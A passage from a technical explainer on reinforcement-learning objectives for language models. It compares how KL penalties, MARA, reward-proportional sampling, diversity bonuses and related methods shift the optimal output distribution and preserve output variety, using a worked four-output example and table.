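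With $w = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, the best $p$ is 0.56. The model then solves 99.9% of the problems within ten tries, compared with 90% if it always used the first method. But if a developer trains for ten tries and then shows users only one answer, the model solves 55% of the problems instead of 90%.

### Which methods move the optimum

To compare the targets, suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0.9 and D has reward 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 4%, 16% and 20%, respectively. Objectives with a KL penalty use a beta of 0.04, and the diversity bonus assumes a squared distance of 1 between any two outputs.

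| Objective | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward or best of $k$ | Any split of A and B | | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| KL penalty | 91.9% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.998 |
| MARA, threshold 0.95 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.999 |
| MARA, threshold 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.967 |
| Reward-proportional | 34.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 0% | 0.969 |
| Diversity bonus, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

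Reward-proportional sampling, inverse probability scaling, MARA and the diversity bonus all change the optimum, and each makes the two best outputs equally likely. Splitting probability evenly between outputs that tie for the highest reward does not lower expected reward. These methods lower it only when they also give probability to weaker outputs such as C. DMPO's added term also changes the optimum, although the result depends on answer length. DPH-RL changes the optimum on mastered questions and leaves it at maximum expected reward on the rest.

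Clipping limits, early stopping, and pass@k on a prompt with known answers only slow the loss of variety. DRIFT's clustered selection and prompt noise also affect the updates without adding a term that rewards variety to the objective. These methods may be enough for a run of fixed length, but variety can keep shrinking if training continues.

Training won't necessarily reach a better optimum. All these methods except DPH-RL's rehearsal learn only from outputs that the current model draws, so a good answer that never appears gets no scaling, correction or bonus. They also protect only the differences that they measure. In the earlier grid with two equally rewarded end points, IPS-GRPO reached both at similar, stable rates throughout training. But Sinha and colleagues had defined an outcome as an end point, and the model still collapsed onto a few paths to each one.
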